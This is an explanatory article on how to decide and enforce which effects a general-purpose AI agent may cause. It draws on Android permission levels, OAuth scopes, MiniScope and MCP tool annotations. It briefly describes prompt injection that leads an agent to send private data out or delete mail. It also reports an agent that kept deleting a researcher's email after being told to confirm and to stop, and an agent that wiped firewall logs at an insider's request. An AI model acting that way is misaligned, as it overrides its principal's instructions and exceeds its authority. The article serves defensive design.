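# Specifying Which Resources Are Dangerous for a General-Purpose AI Agent

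## What has to be decided before an agent is switched on

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Unlike a chatbot, which can only describe the flights to Lisbon, it can buy one and put it in the calendar. Companies already sell such assistants to the public. *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (CBS News, October 2026) names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and includes a description by the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz of personal assistants that read email, order goods and pay bills. Before an agent can do any of this, someone has to give it access and decide which of its possible effects need permission, how narrowly to draw each permission, and what happens when the agent does something that no rule mentions.

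### One agent, its tools and its effects

Suppose a consultant has to visit a client in Lisbon in March and gives an AI agent a short instruction to arrange the trip. The consultant has connected the agent to an email account, a calendar, a web browser, a payment card and a command line, which is a text window for running any program on a computer. The agent has to find free days, book a flight and a hotel, and tell the client when to expect the consultant.

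The consultant is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A *tool* is an operation the agent can call, such as sending an email or running a command. A *resource* is anything the agent can use or change, including a file, an account, the money behind the card, a network connection and the client's attention. An *effect* is a change or disclosure that an action causes, regardless of the tool used.

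An agent can use one tool to produce many different effects, and it can often produce the same effect with different tools. With its email tool, it can confirm a meeting, pass a passport number to a hotel, accept the terms of a contract or offend the client. It can spend €400 on a flight through the airline's checkout page, a command that calls the airline's booking system, or an email that asks a travel agency to book and send an invoice. Each of these is a *route* to the same effect, and a rule that covers only the checkout page leaves the other two open.

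For this reason, a *permission* here means a rule that lets the agent cause a stated kind of effect, and its *scope* means the limits in that rule, such as recipient, amount, destination or duration. "Buy one return flight to Lisbon for at most €400, by Friday" is a permission with a fairly tight scope. A permission rule can have three outcomes: *allow* runs the action, *ask* sends it to a reviewer, usually the consultant, and *never* blocks it. The *default rule* applies to every action that no other rule covers. Suppose the hotel gives members a discount, and the agent sets out to open a loyalty account in the consultant's name. If no rule covers opening accounts, the default rule applies. Opening the account is *overreach* if it goes beyond what the consultant authorised, whether or not it does any harm.

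Security engineers often use a narrower definition. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one folder. Software can easily check permissions in this form, but the consultant cares about effects, so someone has to translate between permissions and effects.

### Why the decision comes first

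Agents work without anyone watching each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that half of the turns taken by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ended within about 45 seconds. But the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Across Anthropic's customers, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to the fact that approving each step gets harder as the number of steps grows.

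Watching the agent would not always help, because it can empty a mailbox faster than its owner can read the first notice. Telling it to be careful is also weak protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites an agent that began deleting a researcher's email although she had told it to confirm before acting, and did not stop when she told it to.

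An agent can also do things that nobody can undo. The consultant can delete a wrong calendar entry, but cannot unsend an email or take back a passport number given to a hotel. An assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could not undo it either, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. The model Claude classified the calls, and nearly half the traffic came from software engineering, where programmers keep old versions and can restore them. The share would presumably be higher for an agent that mostly writes to people and pays for things.

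The consultant can choose "ask" and leave a decision until it comes up, but someone still has to choose beforehand which actions will pause, because pausing at all of them would defeat the purpose of using an agent. *SemaClaw* (2026) argues that requiring approval for every tool call would make its personal agent unusable. It lets tools that stay inside the agent's own workspace run freely and requires consent for each call that reaches outside. That is a sensible starting point, but it would spare the consultant few interruptions, since nearly every useful step in booking a trip reaches outside the workspace.

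### Why an ordinary app is easier

The developer of a flight-tracking app decides what it does before anyone installs it, so a reviewer can list its functions and check whether each one needs the phone's location or contacts. Nobody can write such a list for the consultant's agent, because the command line alone lets it write and run new programs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and includes the "arbitrary range of actions" open to an agent among the reasons its permissions are harder to get right.

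The tools can change too. Many services offer theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent discover and call tools, sometimes in the middle of a task. Yan points out that a tool's technical name may not reveal its consequences, and that no central authority checks whether the tool's description covers all its effects. The consultant could not tell from the name "sync itinerary" whether the tool saves a file or emails the travel plan to six colleagues.

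Even with a fixed set of tools, the right permissions depend on the task. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. An agent that has to summarise the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools there, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would suit the summary, but the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the general point that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. For example, reading the consultant's passport scan is legitimate when booking a flight but excessive when choosing a restaurant.

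The right rule also depends on the user. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This would be too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too permissive for one who never wants the details shared.

Permissions also interact, which makes the decision harder. If an agent can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out, an attacker can plant instructions on a web page that lead it to send the data away. Parkinson and colleagues stress that this danger comes from the combination of permissions and is invisible in any single call. A consultant who considers email, browsing and sending one by one could reasonably approve all three without noticing the danger.

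### Three principles from 1975

Advice on access is much older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. Nearly all later work on permissions leans on three of them: least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation. (Their "principal" is the entity in the computer system that receives authorisations, so on their usage the agent itself could be one.)

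*Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when a privilege is misused. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote jointly, gives two examples of breaches of the principle, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

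Organisations have rarely applied the principle task by task. They grant access by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can compute new permissions each time. Parkinson and colleagues are more cautious, and note that such estimates of what a task requires can be too narrow or too broad. Agents can't be counted on to restrain themselves either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

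Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," so that anything nobody has considered is denied. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the consultant forgets to permit hotel bookings, the agent stops, and the consultant notices and fixes the omission in a minute. If the consultant instead lists what is forbidden and leaves out opening accounts, the agent opens them and nothing looks wrong. They add that in a large system, people will always have given some objects too little thought. This applies even more to an agent whose possible actions nobody can list.

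*Complete mediation* is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same weakness in agents, where an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" if software checks permissions only once, at start-up. Complete mediation also requires checks on every route to a resource. Strict checks on an agent's browser are not enough if the agent can also run commands that aren't checked.

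None of the three principles specifies what the consultant should permit. Applying least privilege requires already knowing what the job needs, and complete mediation guarantees only that the software checks the rules, even if the rules are bad.

### Enforcing permissions and choosing them

Limiting an agent's permissions involves choosing what they should be and making sure the agent stays within them. Engineers have got much further with enforcing permissions than with choosing them.

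Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built a system for enforcing. Each application describes its resources as a tree; a calendar, for instance, divides into years, months and days. A permission joins a part of the tree to an action such as read, write or create. When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it, and a function supplied by the application's developer works out which resources the call needs. A second function subtracts what the user has granted. If *N* is the set of resources the call needs for some action, and *H*₁ to *H*ₙ are the sets the user has granted for that same action, the call goes ahead only if

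*N* \ (*H*₁ ∪ … ∪ *H*ₙ) = ∅,

that is, only if nothing the call needs is left over. The subtraction may err towards refusal, and then the agent sometimes has to ask for access that it strictly already had.

Sharma and Grossman tried this on a trip much like the consultant's. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could not read July or add an event on 29 June. Permission to look at flights did not let it book one. After the user allowed it to book a particular flight, it tried to access the credit card and was refused again. The same permissions held in the browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of a page before the agent saw them. The advantage of attaching permissions to resources instead of tools is that one rule covers both routes. Such permissions guard against an agent that buys a ticket when the user only asked it to find a good flight, or that deletes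 calendar events to make room for new ones. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand, so the trial demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure the rate of failure in ordinary use.

AC4A's protection depends on what people specify. If a developer's function understates what a call touches, AC4A enforces permissions based on that incomplete account. On web pages, elements that nobody has mapped stay visible to the agent, which departs from fail-safe defaults. Sharma and Grossman accept this because most elements are headings, logos and menus. Permissions also last until the user removes them. If a consultant lets the agent move one meeting, the agent can still use that permission a week later to delete another meeting scheduled for the same day as the first.

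AC4A "does not prescribe what permissions should be". Sharma and Grossman assume that it receives the right ones, and they list finding good permissions as an open problem. A user could grant an agent access to everything, and AC4A would enforce that.

This part is hard to engineer for a reason Saltzer and Schroeder identified. They call preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it means showing that somebody anticipated every possible threat. An engineer can test whether AC4A blocks July, but no similar test could show that the consultant should have worried about loyalty accounts.

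### Too loose and too tight

Permissions that are too loose can let an agent do damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on a company's machines. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions allow both.

Tight permissions stop the agent from finishing the job, or make it interrupt so often that people start approving everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. But Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts granted more than they should. If that holds for agents, an overly strict rule can protect less than a moderate one.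 Saltzer and Schroeder, in their principle of *psychological acceptability*, also noted that people make mistakes when they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language.

The consultant notices a permission that is too tight the same afternoon and widens it, but one that is too loose causes no trouble until something goes wrong, so nobody has a reason to narrow it. Permissions will therefore probably drift wider over time, and figures that Parkinson and colleagues collect from ordinary computing are consistent with this. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used 1% of the permissions they held, and of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% had more access than they needed.

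## How Android and OAuth sort permissions

Designers of agent permissions now borrow from two systems that Google used to set permissions for other people's software long before anyone sold agents. Android, Google's phone operating system, controls what each app can do with the phone. OAuth, an open standard that Google's online services use, lets outside software act on a user's account without needing the password.

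### Android's protection levels

An Android app runs in a sandbox, isolated from other apps and from most of the phone. If the app needs something outside the sandbox, its developer has to declare the matching permission in a file that ships with the app. Every permission has a protection level, which determines who grants it and when.

The lowest level is *normal*. Android reserves it for permissions that, according to its documentation, "present very little risk to the user's privacy" and to other apps, such as vibrating the phone or changing the wallpaper. The app store lists these permissions, but the system grants them at installation without a prompt, so Google has in effect written an allow rule for every user.

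Android classes reading the user's contacts or calendar as *dangerous*. The app has to request access while it is running, and the system shows the user a box with the options to allow or deny. Developers are supposed to delay the request until the user does something that needs it, so an app for audio messages should request the microphone only after the user presses the button to send one. In Android 5.1 and earlier, users granted dangerous permissions when they installed or updated an app, before they could see what the app would use them for.

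Android grants *signature* permissions without asking the user, and only to an app that carries the same certificate (a kind of digital seal) as the app or operating system that defined the permission. Most outside developers can effectively never get these permissions.

An app needs two approvals to send text messages. Android classes this permission as dangerous, so the user has to agree, and since Android 10 the app must also be on an allowlist that the installer (usually Google's app store) controls. Users cannot add apps to that list. The phone's default messaging app is an exception and can have the permission from the start. A few especially powerful abilities, such as drawing over other apps, have their own permission level, and the user turns them on in the phone's settings.

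A permission has the same level whichever app requests it. A torch app and a messaging app would show the same prompt for contacts, and the user has to notice that only the messaging app has an obvious reason to read them.

### Internet access and the local network

Android treats internet access as a normal permission, so an app gets it without a prompt. Nearly every app loads something from the internet, and users who saw a prompt for nearly every app would get used to pressing "allow". Sensitive data was also protected separately, so an app that cannot read the contacts cannot send them anywhere. By that reasoning, internet access does little harm by itself.

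Android's *Local network permission* explains that any app with permission to use the internet could also connect to devices on the local network, meaning the printers, televisions and speakers that share a home or office connection. An app could use these devices to form a "fingerprint" of the user and to work out the user's location. A household's collection of devices is distinctive and changes slowly, so an app that can list them has a good chance of recognising the household again. Two phones that can reach the same printer are probably in the same building. A user who had refused an app the location permission might therefore still have revealed their location through the local network.

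Google corrected the mistake in stages. In Android 16 the restriction was optional. Developers could turn it on for their own app on a test phone, see which features broke, and restore access by granting an existing permission for nearby Wi-Fi devices. Android 17 introduced a separate permission, ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK, and blocks local connections by default for any app that targets Android 17 or later, meaning its developer has declared it ready for that version's rules. Apps that target earlier versions and have internet access receive the new permission implicitly until their developers update the target to Android 17 or later.

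Android enforces the block deep in its networking code, so it applies whichever library an app uses to connect. This is close to the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The optional version in Android 16 had a gap because it did not affect requests that a system service made on the app's behalf.

Many apps can avoid the new permission. An app that needs one device can have the system display a list, and the app can then connect only to the device the user picks, such as the living-room television. Only apps that need broad and lasting access, such as one that manages all the devices in a house, should have to request the full permission.

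Android weakens the correction by grouping related permissions to reduce the number of prompts. The local network permission is in the "nearby devices" group with Bluetooth, so a user who once let an app connect to headphones will not see a new prompt when the same app requests access to everything on the home network.

Narrowing a permission after release is hard because working software comes to depend on the wide version. When Android 6 began requesting dangerous permissions at run time instead of at installation, it left existing grants in place, and users had to revoke them one by one. An agent's owner would have the same problem on a smaller scale after building a dozen routines on a permission that turned out too wide.

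### A procedure for choosing how to ask

Google published no test for deciding which of its levels a new permission belonged in. *How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) provided one. At the time, Android showed warnings for 124 permissions at installation, whereas iOS showed prompts for only two, while apps were running. Felt and colleagues thought it was a mistake to use one method for every permission, and proposed choosing a method for each.

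Their main concern was attention. People who meet the same warning again and again stop reading it, and the habit carries over to other warnings that look similar. Slides that Felt and colleagues prepared for the paper cite a study of Windows in which 95% of participants consented to fake security prompts, and a study of Android in which 42% had never noticed the permission lists. A designer should therefore save interruptions for serious matters, and the procedure tries the least intrusive methods first:

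1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Did the user start the action? If so, use a trusted interface.
4. Can the user alter the action, for instance by selecting some photos instead of all of them? If so, use a trusted interface.
5. Does the action have to work later, without the user's immediate approval? If so, show a warning at installation. If not, show a prompt when the app needs the permission.

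A trusted interface is a part of the screen that the phone's operating system draws and controls, so an app cannot fake it. It can be a photo chooser, an editable preview of a text message, or the "send" button itself. The user grants the permission by doing what they were going to do anyway, so Felt and colleagues expect people to pay attention to the interface.

Changing the wallpaper passes at question 1 because the user can undo it. A user cannot undo a vibration, but it is only a nuisance, so it passes at question 2. In the slides' microphone example, a user cannot undo a recording, and a secret one is worse than annoying, but people normally start recordings themselves, so the microphone gets a trusted button. A security app that erases all text messages from a stolen phone needs approval in advance, because the thief has the phone by the time the messages need erasing.

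Apps can still abuse permissions that are granted automatically. Felt and colleagues wanted the phone to show which app last changed the wallpaper or the clock, so that users could reverse the change or remove the app. They conceded that this might not be enough if many developers had a reason to abuse the same permission.

To test the procedure, they merged the permissions of Android, iOS, Windows Phone 7 and Mozilla's web platform into a list of 83. They found that 55% could be granted automatically and 23% through a trusted interface, so more than three quarters would never interrupt the user. Another 16% required a prompt while the app was running, and 6% required a warning at installation. The 20 most popular free iPhone apps would have shown an average of 0.25 prompts each.

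The researchers based these percentages on their own judgement of each permission, and they called the evaluation preliminary. One awkward case was a cycling app that takes a photo at regular distances along a ride. It has to do this without anyone pressing a camera button, so they moved such apps to the video button, with a recording notice that flashes until the ride is over. They also warned against offering developers two ways to get the same permission, because many developers choose the one that is worse for users.

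### How upset users would be

Answering Question 2 requires telling annoyance from harm, which Felt and colleagues wanted designers to do by asking users. Felt, Egelman and Wagner did this in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One* (2012), which asked 3,115 smartphone users how upset they would be about 99 risks associated with 54 phone privileges. A further 41 people, who discussed the risks in their own words, found the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying but might have sought legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked ones.

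*Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices* (Lee, Egelman and colleagues, 2015) includes five risks from the two ends of that ranking in a later survey of 1,782 people. Each participant rated two of the five, imagining that a smartphone app had done these things without asking. The share of "very upset" ratings was 6% for vibrating the phone, 20% for connecting to a Bluetooth device, 56% for taking screenshots of other apps, 58% for unmuting a call, and 92% for making calls or sending texts that cost money.

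Such rankings help identify prompts that nobody needs. They are less reliable at the top of the scale, because people cannot rate a harm they do not understand. Lee and colleagues were surprised that participants considered biometric data, such as heart rate and eye patterns, fairly harmless, and suspected that many did not realise how someone could misuse it. The local network leak would have been similarly hard to rate, since few people asked in 2012 about an app that connects to their printer would have thought it could reveal their location.

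The same survey found that people's reactions depended on who received the data. Averaged over 72 types of data, 42% of ratings were "very upset" when an app sent the data only to its own server, and between 69% and 75% when it shared the data with friends, the public or work contacts. Android's contacts permission controls whether an app can read the address book, but not where the app sends the names afterwards.

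### OAuth scopes and Google's tiers

OAuth controls access to accounts rather than phones. When the consultant connects the agent to Google Calendar, the agent's software opens a Google page in the browser. The consultant signs in there, so the agent never sees the password. The page lists the access the agent is requesting. If the consultant agrees, Google issues an access token, a temporary key that the agent's software attaches to every later request.

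Each token carries one or more *scopes*. An OAuth scope is a short string, such as "calendar.events.readonly", and the service's developers decide which operations it allows. A scope is therefore closer to a whole permission than to the limits written into a permission. After the user first consents, many assistants make their calls without further confirmation. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports this for the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack.

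Google sorts its scopes into three tiers, which determine how closely it examines the developer before the public can use the app normally. *Non-sensitive* scopes, such as access only to the Drive files that a user opens with the app, require little more than a check of the app's name and logo. For a *sensitive* scope, such as sending email from the user's account, the developer has to explain to Google's reviewers why the app needs it. *Restricted* scopes give access to large amounts of private data, such as a whole mailbox or everything in Drive. Google strictly limits how the developer can use this data, and if it passes through the developer's own servers, an outside assessor has to check their security every year. Users see a warning page before using an app that has skipped a required review.

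This resembles Android's treatment of text messages, since a reviewer and the user both have to agree. But Google's tiers mostly reflect how much data an app can see, so reading a mailbox is restricted, while sending mail in the user's name is only sensitive. That is reasonable for an app where a person writes every message. If an agent writes the messages, an email accepting a contract could easily do more damage than reading a hundred newsletters.

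### This amount, to this payee, once

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) identifies a limitation that better tiers would not fix. A scope names a kind of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, but not its details. The bank's server therefore treats every transfer made with the token as equally authorised, whether it is €40 to the airline or €4,000 to a stranger. The consultant wants to permit one payment of at most €400 to one airline, but a scope string has no place to specify the amount, the payee or the number of payments.

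A later addition to OAuth provides one. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* in 2023 as RFC 9396. Software that uses it sends a structured list called "authorization_details", alongside the scopes or in place of them. Every item has a type, and the service defines which fields belong to that type. For the consultant's flight, an item might look like this:

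```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "385.00" },
  "creditorName": "Example Airline"
}
```

The bank can show these details on the consent page, tie the token to them and refuse any payment that does not match. The standard requires the bank to reject any request containing a type it does not recognise, which is a fail-safe default.

Enforcing "once" takes more work because the general format has no field that counts uses. Whoever designs the payment type has to specify a single payment, and the bank has to record that it has already made it. The standard also leaves each service or industry to define its own types, so an agent connected to ten services might have to handle ten vocabularies. The software also needs the particulars before it can request them. The agent can fill in the item above only after it has found the flight, so the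 consultant has to give approval in the middle of the task.

*Beyond OAuth* proposes to get the particulars from the user's instruction instead. Its system, PAuth, turns the wording of a task into signed records of the exact calls the task implies, and the service checks each call against them. In tests, some of which included planted text meant to hijack the agent, PAuth admitted every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. Real instructions are often vaguer than test tasks, though. "Arrange the trip", for example, does not specify an airline or a price. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also warns that a manipulated prompt could lead such a system to authorise more than the user intended.

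### Computing the smallest sufficient set

Most services still offer only scopes, so an agent's developer has to pick from the ones available. MiniScope, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, automates the choice. It first ranks scopes by breadth, using the lists that services publish of the operations, or *methods*, each scope unlocks. If scope A unlocks everything that scope B does and more, MiniScope places A above B. Google Calendar's 17 scopes, which cover 37 methods, form a single tree five levels high. Slack's 84 scopes form a nearly flat collection because few of them are broad.

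The names of scopes turned out to be a poor guide. The name "events.readonly" suggests a broader scope than "events.owned.readonly", which covers only events on calendars that the user owns. MiniScope ranks "events.readonly" as narrower and less sensitive because it unlocks fewer methods. The mismatch is due as much to the measure as to the names, since MiniScope counts what an app can do and ignores how much data it can reach.

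The second step starts from the agent's plan, a list of the calls it intends to make. Of the 37 calendar methods, 24 are available through more than one branch of the tree, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call does not always allow the fewest methods in total. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A allows the first call and one other method, and scope B allows the second call and three others. Scope C allows both calls and three other methods. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, which allow six methods between them, while C alone allows five.

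MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem. For each scope *v*, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if it does not, and let cost(*v*) be the number of methods that the scope unlocks. MiniScope minimises

Σᵥ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one chosen scope allows it. If the user has already granted some scopes, MiniScope fixes their *x*ᵥ at 1 and looks for the cheapest addition. It then puts any new scopes to the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse. Afterwards it checks every call against what the user has granted.

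Zhu and colleagues give an example of how this helps. A user asks the agent to answer an email, and the plan needs read-only access to Gmail. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the smallest sufficient set becomes full access, and the user sees a request that makes no sense for answering an email.

They also applied the calculation to existing products and found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude with more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that unlocked 50 methods when it needed only 32. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting mail, although the interface advertised only reading. Language models from 2025, given the same plans and scope lists, often chose scopes that allowed more access than necessary. The worst average was 2.19 times as many methods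 as necessary.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests still led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A language model playing a security-conscious user had to confirm a quarter as often as when every method needed its own approval. Both the users and the requests were synthetic, so these figures are at best a rough guide.

MiniScope finds the least access for the agent's plan, which may not be the least for the consultant's task. If the agent plans to search the whole mailbox for a date that is also in the calendar, MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes for searching the mailbox. There may also be no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues never discuss whether their best answer is unique. Two sets of scopes can both be sufficient while each allows something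 the other does not. For example, one may allow reading settings and the other reading attendees' free hours. Counting methods will favor one set or produce a tie, but the user may care much more about one than the other.

MiniScope also doesn't restrict what an agent does within a scope once the user has granted it. An agent with permission to send Slack messages can typically write to anyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MiniScope could read the recipient from the agent's plan and limit the permission to that person. They left this as an option because they feared that users would get so many detailed requests that they would start approving them without reading them.

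### From apps to agents

Much of this works for agents with little change. The consultant could let the agent make calendar entries freely, since they are easy to delete, and could treat each email as a draft with a "send" button that the agent cannot press. As with Android's device list, the consultant could pick the one folder that the agent may open.

But Android and OAuth both rely on a fixed list of functions. Felt and colleagues could sort 83 permissions because a phone has a limited number of abilities and its maker knows them all. Sorting the abilities of an agent with a command line would have no natural end. Even where a list of OAuth scopes exists, it describes an agent's tools rather poorly.

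Both systems also rely on the developer knowing in advance what the software will need. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent's needs can change during a task, when a new subgoal comes up. The developer of a general assistant has a strong incentive to request every permission at the start, as some of the connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined seem to have done. A reviewer at Google could examine such an assistant thoroughly and still not know what it will later do with a user's mailbox.

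It is also harder to tell who started an agent's action. Pressing a camera button is good evidence that the user wants a photo. The consultant started the trip to Lisbon, but it is unclear whether they also started the agent's fourth email to the client. If they did, almost everything the agent does counts as initiated by the user, and the question no longer distinguishes one action from another. If they did not, most of the agent's serious actions require prompts, an outcome Felt and colleagues designed their procedure to avoid.

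*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests finer-grained limits on an agent. It would restrict which tools the agent can see, allow a call only if the current step needs the tool, and restrict the details of each call, such as the recipient, the file or the amount. It would also limit how much data comes back to the model and how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent. OAuth scopes mainly cover the choice of tools, and Rich Authorization Requests add the details of a call where a service has defined those details. Neither Android nor OAuth was built to check whether the current step needs the tool, because an app's developer had normally settled that before the user installed the app.

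## Listing the effects an agent can have

Android's makers had a full list of the phone's abilities to sort, but for an agent the consultant, or the company that sells it, has to write the list. It will never be complete, but a rule can only name effects that somebody has thought of. The work has five steps:

1. Write down every tool the agent can call, including tools it can discover in the middle of a task.
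2. For each tool, name the effects it can have, in words the principal would use, such as "spends money".
3. For each effect, work backwards and look for every other route to it.
4. Look for effects that arise only when the agent combines actions.
5. Record which version of each tool the list describes, and repeat the work when a tool changes.

Step 3 catches what step 2 misses. A consultant who goes through the tools one by one may look at the email tool and think only of messages. Starting from money leaving the account, the same person is more likely to remember that an email can ask a travel agency to book. For the agent that arranges the Lisbon trip, the list might begin like this:

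| Effect | Routes | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Read private mail | Email tool; webmail in the browser; a command that opens the mail program's files | The mailbox also holds password-reset links |
| Tell the client something | Email tool; webmail; a calendar invitation | Deleting a shared meeting can send a notice to every guest |
| Spend money | Checkout page; booking command; email to a travel agency | A free trial can turn into a subscription |
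| Disclose the passport number | Booking form; email attachment; upload by command | A web search that contains the number discloses it too |
| Accept terms | Box on a checkout page; email that agrees to an offer | A hotel's cancellation terms may come with the booking |
| Run a new program | Command line | The program may open a new route to any other effect |
| Disclose the client's documents to a hotel | Any route that reads them, followed by any route that sends | Both steps may be permitted |

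A row is detailed enough when the consultant would want the same rule for everything in it. "Uses email" is too broad, since most people would treat reading and sending differently. Short lists are easier to manage, but they leave gaps. Yan's study of users had four categories (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). Five of the study's 18 actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

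### Labels that come with the tools

Step 2 would be quick if every tool arrived with a reliable account of its effects. MCP has a place for one. A server, the program through which a service offers its tools, can attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. The schema of the Model Context Protocol defines them as follows:

- *Read-only*: the tool does not modify its environment. If the annotation is missing, the assumed answer is no.
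- *Destructive*: the tool may destroy or overwrite something, where a non-destructive tool only adds. The assumed answer is yes.
- *Idempotent*: repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect. The assumed answer is no.
- *Open-world*: the tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does. The assumed answer is yes.

The defaults are fail-safe because they treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy things and reach strangers. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol suggest that a host (the application that runs the agent and connects it to servers) could skip confirmation for read-only tools and show a warning before destructive ones.

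The annotations cover fewer of the consultant's worries than their names suggest. Buying a ticket adds a booking and sending an email adds a message, so a developer could honestly label both tools non-destructive, even though the consultant may be unable to undo either action. A tool that reads the passport scan counts as read-only, and none of the four annotations covers money or private data. In March, five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI for labelling trust and sensitivity.

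The consultant also cannot assume that most tools only look things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

Labels can also be false. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires software that connects to a server to treat the server's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how anyone could use a flag they knew they could not trust. The designers compromised by calling the annotations hints and letting each host decide how much to rely on them. The maintainers concede in their post that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They add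 that most hosts trust any server the user has installed, which makes the requirement rather weak in practice.

Honest developers also leave gaps. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code across 2,214 servers and found widespread mismatches, including undeclared side effects. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 working servers and found that 58.8% had no annotations. Of the servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none.

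*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. The "destructive" field was filled in for 65.8% of them, but that figure overstates how many have a useful label, because one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set every field, and the field has no meaning for a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of the tools had a "destructive" label that applied to them, and 3.1% were marked as tools that might destroy something.

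Even a correct warning does nothing if the host ignores it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts and found that 32 had no approval step in their default setup. This does not show how many users are unprotected, because operators can turn on an approval step and the study counted hosts rather than their users.

For the consultant's list, annotations are useful mainly as warnings. A developer has little reason to invent a warning, so one from an unknown server is worth taking seriously, but a reassurance from the same server is very weak evidence of safety.

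### Labelling tools from their descriptions

If the annotations are missing or doubtful, a person can work out a tool's effects from its description. Yan tested whether software can do this too, using a corpus of 538 tools from 36 MCP servers. The corpus includes each tool's name, description and accepted inputs.

Yan labels each tool in three ways. *Action type* records what the tool can do: read or search, create, modify, delete, send, spend, run something, control a physical device, handle credentials or identity, or something else. A tool can have several action types. *Data sensitivity* records whether it handles health, identity, financial or location data or personal messages. *Externality* records whether it affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Separate labels help with cases such as reading a bank statement, which is a mild action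 on sensitive data.

Three people independently labelled 120 of the tools, a set that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yan then compared four automatic methods with the human labels for action type:

| Method | Complete set of labels correct | Main action correct |
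|---|---|---|
| Language model given the definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords such as "delete" in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| OAuth-style scopes (read, write or admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |

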